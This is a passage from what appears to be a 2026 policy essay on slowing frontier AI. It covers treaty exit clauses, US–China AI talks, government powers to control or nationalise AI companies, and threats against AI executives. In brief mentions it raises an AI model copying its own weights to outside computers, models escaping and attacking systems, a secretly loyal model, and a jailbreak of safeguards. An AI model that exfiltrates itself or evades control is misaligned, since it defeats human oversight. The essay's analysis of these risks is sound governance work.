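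The result also changes if Gan replaces the invented risks with those from his takeoff scenario. At first, restarting is so dangerous that the leader would rather be overtaken, so its threat to restart does not deter the follower. After six months of safety research, the threat becomes credible, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, cooperation holds for only a few days, because each country gains less by avoiding a race.

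### Ending an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them set conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover how an unhappy member can leave.

Finke proposes a five-year limit on the compute used for training. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the member countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A country could leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider catching up. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build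 a frontier data centre.

Leaving the conditions until later is sensible, because nobody knows how to write good ones yet. For example, even a well-defended system can fail the seemingly clear rule that people must be unable to trick a model into harmful answers. When the developers of one such system invited the public to try, several people succeeded on all ten test cases within five days.

What happens when governments disagree matters just as much. Under Finke's plan, a country that wanted the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Under MIRI's plan, a country that wanted the ban to continue could refuse to accept that anyone had solved alignment.

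Countries do use exit clauses. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year. Leaving openly is less dangerous than cheating, because inspectors can stay during the notice period while other countries prepare. But four months' notice is of little use to a country that needs six months to restart its own research.

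If an agreement collapsed after five years, the compute built up in the meantime could make AI progress much faster than before. If compute doubled every six months, each country would have about 1,000 times as much as at the start. Assuming research speed grows with the square root of compute, research would move about 32 times as fast, and progress that would have taken 18 months could take one month.

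One proposed remedy is to disable all the compute added during the agreement if it collapses. Each country would return to roughly where it started, so neither would gain much by breaking the agreement openly. Finke describes a possible mechanism from earlier proposals: members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop it by withholding them. The keys wouldn't affect hidden chips, and an enemy could steal or misuse them. Hospitals and banks might also depend on the newer chips by the time the agreement collapsed, so governments might not dare to disable them.

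### Surveillance and lost benefits

A long-lasting agreement would require a lot of surveillance. Governments would know where every large group of chips was, what it was doing, and who could improve on that work. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider a race more dangerous, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. Their comparison is fair for somebody who thinks superintelligence is close, but somebody who thinks it is decades away would expect much less benefit from the surveillance. Narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse, although countries would want to keep much of the inspectors' work secret.

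How much people would give up depends on how long the agreement lasts. Under MIRI's treaty, they could keep using existing models, but developers couldn't train replacements even at the scale of DeepSeek-R1. If stronger AI would have cured common diseases, a delay of several decades could lead to an enormous number of deaths, as Bostrom's calculation suggests. Scher and colleagues reply that governments wouldn't accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. That argument supports a pause better than a halt lasting decades. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think governments should prepare for a longer one in case five years isn't enough.

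The United States would also give up more than China, since it has better models and far more chips. Inspectors might discover American companies' secrets. MIRI admits both drawbacks, and any president who proposed the treaty would have to defend them to Congress.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The political will for the draft treaty doesn't exist, according to the paper that proposes it. President Trump and President Xi have nevertheless started to talk about AI. At their Washington summit in September 2026, they established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the talks aren't limited to systems more capable than people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)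 confirmed both steps from the Chinese side. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,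 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work.

None of these steps limits training or lets anyone inspect a data centre. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Xi gives up little by asking for cooperation while China is behind, so his words are weak evidence that he would admit American inspectors.

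Chip controls make the problem worse. The American rule restricting China's access to rented chips took effect on the day the presidents met, and Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the United States then asked China to declare all its chips, China might suspect that the real purpose was to find the smuggled ones. Negotiators could offer to relax the controls somewhat in exchange for inspections, but China would then catch up sooner if the agreement failed.

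The small steps are still useful, since both MIRI and Barnett recommend building trust before asking for inspections. An incident channel could help if a model escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other. The two governments could next exchange lists of their largest data centres. Neither would reveal much, because satellites can already see these sites. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

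## How a government could take control of an AI company

A pause agreed with China would slow American AI only if the US government could make American companies stop. Congress could pass a law requiring them to, but a president who didn't want to wait could try to use existing powers. The Trump administration used several of these powers on AI companies in 2026, mostly to decide who could use a finished model.

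### The powers, from weakest to strongest

| Power | What it lets the government decide | Could it stop a training run? | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract conditions | What agencies buy and how they may use it | Only if the company agrees | Agencies can't punish a company for its opinions |
| Review before release | When customers get a model | No | A compulsory review needs a law |
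| Export controls | Which foreigners may have the weights, and perhaps use the model | Indirectly, by keeping foreign researchers away from it | Using a model over the internet may not be an export |
| Orders under the Defense Production Act | Which work a company does first, and what it reports | Perhaps, by filling the chips with other work | The order must serve national defence |
| Shares in the company | Whatever the votes or vetoes attached to the shares cover | Yes, with a majority or a specific veto | The owners must agree or receive compensation |
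| Emergency seizure | How the company operates while the government holds it | Yes | A president needs a law that allows it |
| Full ownership | Everything | Yes | Congress must authorise it and pay the owners |

Government agencies can easily attach conditions to their purchase contracts. They could even require slower research, but a company with plenty of other customers could turn the contract down.

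Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president make companies fill defence orders ahead of other work. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make AI developers share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. Sharing this information doesn't slow research, but an order for security work could if it took up enough of the chips a company uses for research. The government would have to pay for the work, and a judge might object if officials placed the order only to keep the chips busy. Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

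Shares give a government control only through the rights attached to them. When the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it got no seat on the board. It got more control over US Steel that year from a single "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto large training runs at little cost. The company would have to agree to this, perhaps in exchange for a federal approval it needed.

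### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the steel mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, so he returned the mills. No law authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents that power and decided against it. Two laws let a president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it hadn't met them.

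Judges still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. No law clearly authorises a president to seize an AI company, so the company could make much the same argument as the mill owners. Congress could pass such a law. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models, but only after a catastrophic incident.

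Truman's government held the steel mills for 55 days before it lost in the Supreme Court. If a president stopped every frontier developer for that long, it would prevent about 42% growth in METR's time horizon, at the latest rate. But a judge could suspend the order within days, so nobody could count on a delay that long.

A seizure would be expensive even if a law allowed it. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government can't take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means the market price. A funding round in May valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), about an eighth of what the federal government spends in a year. But the duty to pay wouldn't necessarily delay a takeover, because owners can sue for the money afterwards.

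The government usually owes owners no compensation for a rule that leaves them with a valuable business. It could therefore slow research far more cheaply by setting a compute floor than by buying the companies.

### Control without ownership

In 2024, a group of AI governance researchers argued that the United States was unlikely to take ownership of its AI companies. They expected the government instead to add powers over the companies one by one as it became more worried about national security, until it had a great deal of control. They called this "soft nationalisation".

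The researchers listed 13 sets of measures, from closer oversight and limits on customers to government shareholdings. They thought full nationalisation unlikely because the companies were so valuable and American politicians preferred private competition. A government that could already control the military uses of AI would also gain little by owning the developer. The researchers predicted that the United States wouldn't slow frontier AI unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same.

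One reader objected that the legal and economic obstacles would matter much less if the government became frightened enough of superintelligence. It would then either nationalise the companies or control them so tightly that ownership made no practical difference.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first big test of government control in 2026 began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department wanted the right to use any AI model it bought "for any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to rule out using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

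In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", as Kahn recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The label stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their government work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A federal judge found that the government had probably retaliated illegally against the company for its speech, according to an executive quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*.

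The dispute threatened Anthropic's sales but not its research. The department also wanted fewer restrictions on AI, so it had no reason to ask for slower development.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included those in the United States, even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

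The government acted because someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

The Commerce Department was the first to use export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It did so by letter, which let it impose a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. But it isn't clear that a foreigner who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts it, because the user never sees the weights or the code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A company sued on those grounds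 on 23 June, but the department withdrew the controls a week later.

Export law fits weights much better, because they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights wouldn't affect ordinary users, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would affect employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. A control on weights therefore has a stronger legal basis and is also more likely to slow research.

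Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, suggested that applying the June order to every company might even make it illegal to develop frontier models, because so many foreigners work on them. That seems too strong, since companies could continue with their remaining staff. They would work more slowly, but they would also lose foreign safety researchers, including some who might fix the flaws that worried the government.

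After about two weeks, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Anthropic fully restored both models on 1 July. It had agreed to give officials its future frontier models for testing before release, and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. Those promises may eventually cause more delay than the order did.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

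On 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic order, Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. The order said that it did not authorise a compulsory licence.

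Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Compliance was nominally voluntary, and OpenAI, which had planned an open launch, complied the next day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The full release came on 9 July, after what Altman called "many changes" following talks with the administration (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

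No law compelled OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models overnight, so refusing would have been risky. This is why the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

The big companies agreed to the finished framework at the White House on 4 August, but the administration wouldn't publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining either condition. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, which would leave out the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

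In September, 28 organisations, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, signed a letter asking Trump to release the framework (ARI, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still secret on 13 October. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to discuss it. A company that wasn't at the August meeting therefore can't easily tell whether its next model would need a review.

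### Customers waited while research continued

| Government action | Who had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers and some Anthropic employees | 19 days, or about two weeks for selected American users of Mythos |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Everyone outside a small group of partners | 13 days |
| Review under the August framework | Customers and possibly the developer's own staff | Up to 30 days for each model |

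These delays probably did little to slow frontier AI development. OpenAI could use GPT-5.6 internally throughout the limited release, and in July it was already testing the stronger research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic may have lost some work from its foreign employees, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. METR still found in October that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

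A ban on serving customers can even help research. When Anthropic switched off Fable, it could in principle have used the idle chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project's first rule would instead let companies serve customers but forbid them to do research.

The August framework may come closer to slowing research. Nolan reports that companies must keep a model in a high-security environment during the review and limit their own employees' access to it. At METR's latest growth rate, a model 30 days older has a time horizon about 17% shorter, so researchers who had to use the previous model would be at a slight disadvantage. But companies reportedly submit models when they are almost ready to launch, and by then researchers may already have used them for weeks. Companies can also continue training the next model.

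So far, the soft nationalisation forecast has held up well. The government gained control over releases without owning any company, and it did not try to slow research. The researchers expected officials to choose suitable combinations of measures, but in 2026 the government mostly improvised. The Cairo Review expects this to continue, with each crisis leading to new powers and full nationalisation remaining a last resort.

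The Cairo Review also lists developments that could lead the US government to take over an AI company, including military dependence on AI and a Chinese breakthrough. Either would give the government a reason to speed up the company's research.

### Proposals for public ownership

The most detailed proposal is Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The government would get voting shares and board seats, which it could use to block decisions it considered harmful, according to *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). With half the votes, it could probably get a training run cancelled. But Sanders presented the fund mainly as a way to share AI's profits and protect the public, and the bill wouldn't require the government to slow AI development.

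At Anthropic's May valuation, the tax would take about $480 billion of the company's stock. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that the Fifth Amendment forbids taking the stock without compensation, even if Congress calls it a tax. Sanders's supporters could answer that Congress has broad powers to tax. A tax that transfers half of a few named companies would be an unusual test of those powers, and the companies could probably keep it in court for years.

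*Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials have discussed a gentler version with AI executives. Companies would voluntarily give the government shares, and the returns might go to households as dividends. Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025. Trump said that if Americans shared in AI's success, "they're going to like it better". If the government promised people dividends, it would also find it harder to restrict the companies that fund them.

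The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have called for the government to nationalise the AI companies if markets reject them. The government did something similar in 2008, when it took 79.9% of the troubled insurer AIG in exchange for a rescue loan. A takeover after a crash would cost much less than one today, but a company that investors had abandoned would already be struggling to pay for chips, so public money might speed its research up again.

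Other talk of nationalisation has had little to do with slowing AI either. Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned that the industry would bring nationalisation on itself if it took people's jobs and refused to help the military. Altman has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he didn't think this likely (Wilkins, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning.

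### Running the company afterwards

A government that took over an AI company could not make its researchers stay, which could give them leverage over it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was reinstated within five days.

Resignations would be a disaster for a government that wanted to build stronger AI. They would matter less to one that wanted delay, unless the researchers joined a rival, so taking over only one company is risky. Some researchers might also leave the country. Kahn reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus warned the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home. The government could try to classify their work, but the First Amendment severely limits its power to stop people publishing what they know.

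China's government would face a similar problem, although it has far more power over its companies. The Cairo Review argues that a Chinese developer could fall behind after a takeover if it lost its best engineers, even with privileged access to the state's computers. The government can already influence companies through licences, state contracts and the allocation of compute, so it has little need to own them.

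Occupying an American company's offices wouldn't secure its model weights. Copies may be on machines owned by Amazon, Google or another cloud provider, and officials would need the company's engineers to find them all. An angry employee could leak a copy before they did. A government that only wanted to stop a training run might do better to approach the cloud provider, which can cut off access to the chips. Cloud providers already have some influence over the government's decisions, since Amazon reportedly gave officials the warning that led to the Fable order.

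Foreign investors would complicate a takeover further. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers, and Anthropic has raised money from state funds in Singapore and Qatar. These investors would want compensation too, and some might be able to claim it under trade agreements. Their investments could give a president another legal argument for a takeover, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers property in which foreigners have an interest. But that law exempts "informational materials", and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests a model and its answers might count as such.

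Finally, the government would need people who understood the company's work. Officials can withdraw a finished model by sending a letter, but to slow research without also stopping safety work, they would have to know what thousands of computing jobs were for and notice when managers were misleading them. Altman called the government's technical ability "impressive" after the GPT-5.6 talks, but officials had just approved his product, which gave him good reason to be polite. According to Nolan, a mixture of administration officials will run the August framework's reviews, with no single agency in charge. Placing permanent staff inside the companies, as the Institute for Progress recommends for CAISI, would give the government some of the knowledge it needed before a crisis forced it to act.

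## Whether taking control would be justified

A president who found a lawful way to take over an AI company would still need a good reason to do it. Whether a takeover would be justified depends largely on what the government wanted the company for, since an administration trying to beat China would run it very differently from one trying to arrange a pause. Both supporters and opponents of state control often overlook this purpose.

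### Who should decide

The most common argument for state control is that a few executives shouldn't make decisions that could endanger everyone. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that shouldn't be left to oligarchs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the argument at more length in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares private control of superintelligence to giving a chief executive command of the nuclear arsenal. The American military could already seize power if it wanted to, he writes, but tested laws, courts and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, prevent it, without companies needing their own nuclear weapons to keep the military in check.

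That is a strong argument against leaving executives unchecked, but it doesn't show that the government has to own their companies. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah prefers a golden share, like the one in US Steel. If that proved too weak, he would consider treating AI companies like public utilities, whose prices and services American regulators have supervised since the late nineteenth century.

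He also reports an argument for acting through Congress. When an administration negotiates a stake privately, as it did with Intel, voters learn little about the terms. An act of Congress is public, and legislators can attach rules on conflicts of interest. The secrecy of the August review framework suggests that this openness matters. Voters can remove a president, which they can't do to a chief executive, but they need to see the president's decisions to judge them.

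### Ending the race at home

A single authority could stop a race that no company can stop alone. In Gan's model, three companies that set their pace jointly go far more slowly than three that race. Aschenbrenner similarly suggests that the United States might want to "spend" its lead on solving safety problems. Separate companies would have to coordinate to do that.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that merging the companies would reduce racing between them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could also slow the companies without merging them. Some competition is also useful, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

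Merging the companies would also make it easier to go faster. Suppose three equal companies each use half their compute for capability research. Under the square-root assumption, a merged project that kept the same share would move about 1.7 times as fast as one company. It could match one company's old pace with a sixth of the combined compute, or half that pace with about 4%. Bureaucracy might slow the merged project somewhat, as Forethought points out, but the project's speed would depend far more on its managers' instructions.

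### Keeping the weights safe

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would justify a government project. He doubts a private company could withstand a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights. Protecting them would require severe vetting, constant monitoring and secure workplaces for researchers, and physical defences for the data centres.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on defending them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably try harder and start earlier. Forethought therefore thinks that merging the companies would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China. It sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't help secure several companies instead, though it admits it has little expertise in security. The case for a merger would be much stronger if it were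 possible to make only one project secure enough.

### Power in one place

The most serious objection is that whoever controls the government would also control the most powerful AI. Forethought guesses that a merger would be "probably net bad" for this reason, but is very unsure. Outside companies could no longer expose a government project's failures, and the project would have little commercial reason to share its best models.

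Aschenbrenner's comparison with the military is weakest on the risk of a coup. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse to take part. In later work on AI-enabled coups, Forethought warns that leaders might no longer need those people if AI systems could do their jobs. Somebody could also train a model to be secretly loyal to one person, and with a single project, fewer independent experts would be able to notice. A chief executive might attempt the same thing, as Aschenbrenner fears, but if there were several companies, rivals would at least have comparable systems.

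Good design could reduce the danger. For example, a central project could do only pretraining and safety tests, then give several private companies access to slightly weaker models to adapt and sell. Congress could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But a government could later repeal these limits, and Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project once it became very powerful.

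Forethought's conclusion also depends on how it weighs the risks. It puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who put that chance at 75% might accept more concentrated power in exchange for slower AI progress, provided the government really would go slower.

### Innovation and free speech

The free-market R Street Institute argues that state control would replace competition with political favours, as companies tried to please officials and officials protected established companies. Its best evidence is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to reform the board, decided that the government should abolish it because the airlines had so much influence over it.

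Somebody who wants frontier development to slow down won't mind losing some innovation. But officials could also slow useful applications and safety research, or use their powers for unrelated purposes. The Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A future administration could similarly use its share in an AI company to keep a data centre open in a swing state.

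In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) reply that American national laboratories have a good record in fields such as spaceflight and nuclear power. They would put the companies' researchers in similar laboratories under Congress and run the data centres like local water or electricity utilities. Public laboratories wouldn't need to duplicate each other's training runs to impress investors, and the government could limit training according to its cost and public benefit. Few other proposals for public ownership include any limit on training, though Congress would still have to decide how strict to make this one.

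R Street's worry about free speech is harder to answer, because millions of people get information from these models and officials who controlled the companies could shape what the models say. A golden share that covered only large training runs would give officials no direct say over a model's output. They could still threaten to block the next run unless the company changed that output, so the law would need to require written reasons for blocking a run that a court could check.

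### How rivals would respond

MIRI, which later published the draft treaty, compared four ways of governing AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It rated the risks of each as follows:

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
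| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threatening to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are MIRI's own judgements, and MIRI favours a halt. It also defines the national project as a race for control over AI worldwide, which makes high risk ratings for war and loss of control almost unavoidable. A government project with orders to go slowly would need to be rated separately. MIRI acknowledges that bringing developers together could make a later halt easier, because fewer would have to agree.

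China might not trust those orders, however. It could merge its own companies, try harder to steal American model weights, or threaten Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to his essays, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a contest more likely. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly predicting a government project rather than recommending one, but he also calls it the only sane option and wants it to win the race against authoritarian states.

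A government that took control in order to slow down would therefore need to let outsiders check that it had slowed down. Several countries could instead share a project, but they would first have to agree on who was in charge. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) explores this option.

### The atomic bomb under public ownership

The American atomic programme shows that who owns a project is a poor guide to how fast it moves. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. The government responded slowly. By Aschenbrenner's account, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and Szilard thought the government's slowness delayed the work by at least a year. The full-scale effort began in December 1941 and tested a bomb in July 1945. According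 to MIRI, the project at its peak took about half a percent of American GDP, equivalent to roughly $150 billion a year today.

The United States started the Manhattan Project partly because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had evidence that Germany was nowhere near one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the first test took place two months after Germany surrendered. A government AI project created to beat China might be just as hard to stop if China fell behind.

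Congress replaced the wartime arrangements with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act moved the programme from the army to a commission of five civilians and made the government the owner of bomb material and the plants that produced it. It treated most information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody discovered it, and created a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission.

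This was far more legitimate than an army project that most of Congress hadn't known about, but it didn't slow the weapons programme. The American arsenal grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to around 300 in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960. In 1949, the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The advisers' chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, lost his security clearance in 1954 after a hearing that examined his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

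Secrecy did not preserve the American lead either. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the wartime vetting, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb, and the Soviets tested their own in 1949.

The same public ownership later made it easy to stop nuclear testing. In 1958, President Eisenhower suspended tests without having to buy out an owner or win a lawsuit, and the Soviet Union and Britain suspended theirs too. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States quickly followed.

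Governments have also sped up and slowed down private companies:

| Owner | Government wanted speed | Government wanted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | Boeing's B-29 bomber in the Second World War | Strep A vaccines, while American regulators banned human trials |
| Government | The wartime atomic project | Nuclear tests, 1958–61 |

The atomic case differs from AI in two ways that make government ownership less useful for slowing AI. Bomb material is scarce and hard to make, whereas anybody can copy a model's weights. The government also controlled the bomb from the start, while it would have to take AI from companies with millions of customers. A law that nationalised every developer without limiting training would not guarantee any delay.

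### Testing an emergency order

Any use of state power against the companies should have legal authority, be necessary and proportionate, end by a fixed date, and be open to review by courts and the legislature.

Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets the president suspend frontier training for 30 days after a serious loss of control. During training, one company's model then copies its own weights to outside computers. Investigators find that two rival companies use the same flawed safeguards. The president orders all three companies to stop training stronger models and using their newest models for capability research. Customers can still use the companies' products, and safety research continues.

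The order would have legal authority only if Congress had already passed a law authorizing it, and no such law exists yet. A president could act first and ask Congress for approval afterwards, as Abraham Lincoln did when he suspended the right to challenge detention in 1861. But Congress took almost two years to approve that, and an AI emergency would be over long before then.

An order is necessary only if nothing milder would work. The company whose model escaped might stop without one, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. Its rivals have less reason to stop, because they haven't had an accident and could gain customers while it is stopped. So the order may be more necessary for them.

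To judge whether the order is proportionate, the president has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm it causes. About 5.1 million people die worldwide every 30 days. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, and the order postponed that benefit by the full 30 days, about 510,000 more people would die. With eight billion people alive, the order would still, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points.

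That threshold is so low that even a foolish restriction could pass. Officials who believe extinction is possible can justify almost any measure by comparing the stakes, so the necessity test has to be the main limit on what they can do. In this case, it would rule out shutting down customers' products, because the danger arose in training.

The order would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. Letting the president renew it instead rarely works as a limit. A national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. A firm end date is also risky, because Congress might fail to agree on an extension, and the companies could then restart with the flaw unrepaired.

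Finally, each company could challenge the order in court within a week, with a judge who is cleared to see secret evidence. A judge can check whether the escape happened, whether the law covers it and whether officials considered a milder measure, but can't estimate the chance of an AI takeover. If the judge could suspend the order before the hearing, the order might buy no time, so the law should keep it in force until then.

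With those conditions, the order would be justified, but seizing the three companies would not, because the order achieves the same delay with far less power. Seizing them would become necessary only if managers defied the order or auditors couldn't tell whether the managers were obeying it.

### Threats and attacks in 2026

Employees, activists and armed groups have no legal authority to stop an AI company by force, but a few people have already used or threatened violence. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that officers found a manifesto that advocated killing AI chief executives and investors.

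In June, police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped the man accused of the firebomb attack (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The case hadn't reached trial by 8 July, when a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing and new details of his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

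Five days after the attack, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed. He said he needed to warn somebody, and there was no violence or arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to mutilate employees' children. Ellis and colleagues also found records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

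Local officials have faced threats over data centres too. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, add that police have arrested residents at public meetings, although an arrest at a meeting doesn't mean that anybody was violent. By October, the subject worried security researchers enough for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to publish an analysis by McCabe (2026), *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*

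### Why extreme stakes don't justify private force

The argument for force starts from the principle, which most people accept, that a person may use violence to stop a killer if there is no other way. If a company is about to cause human extinction, the argument goes, using force to stop it defends everyone alive. There is also a precedent for sabotaging a dangerous technology. In 1943, Norwegian commandos wrecked a plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research, and few people condemn them for it.

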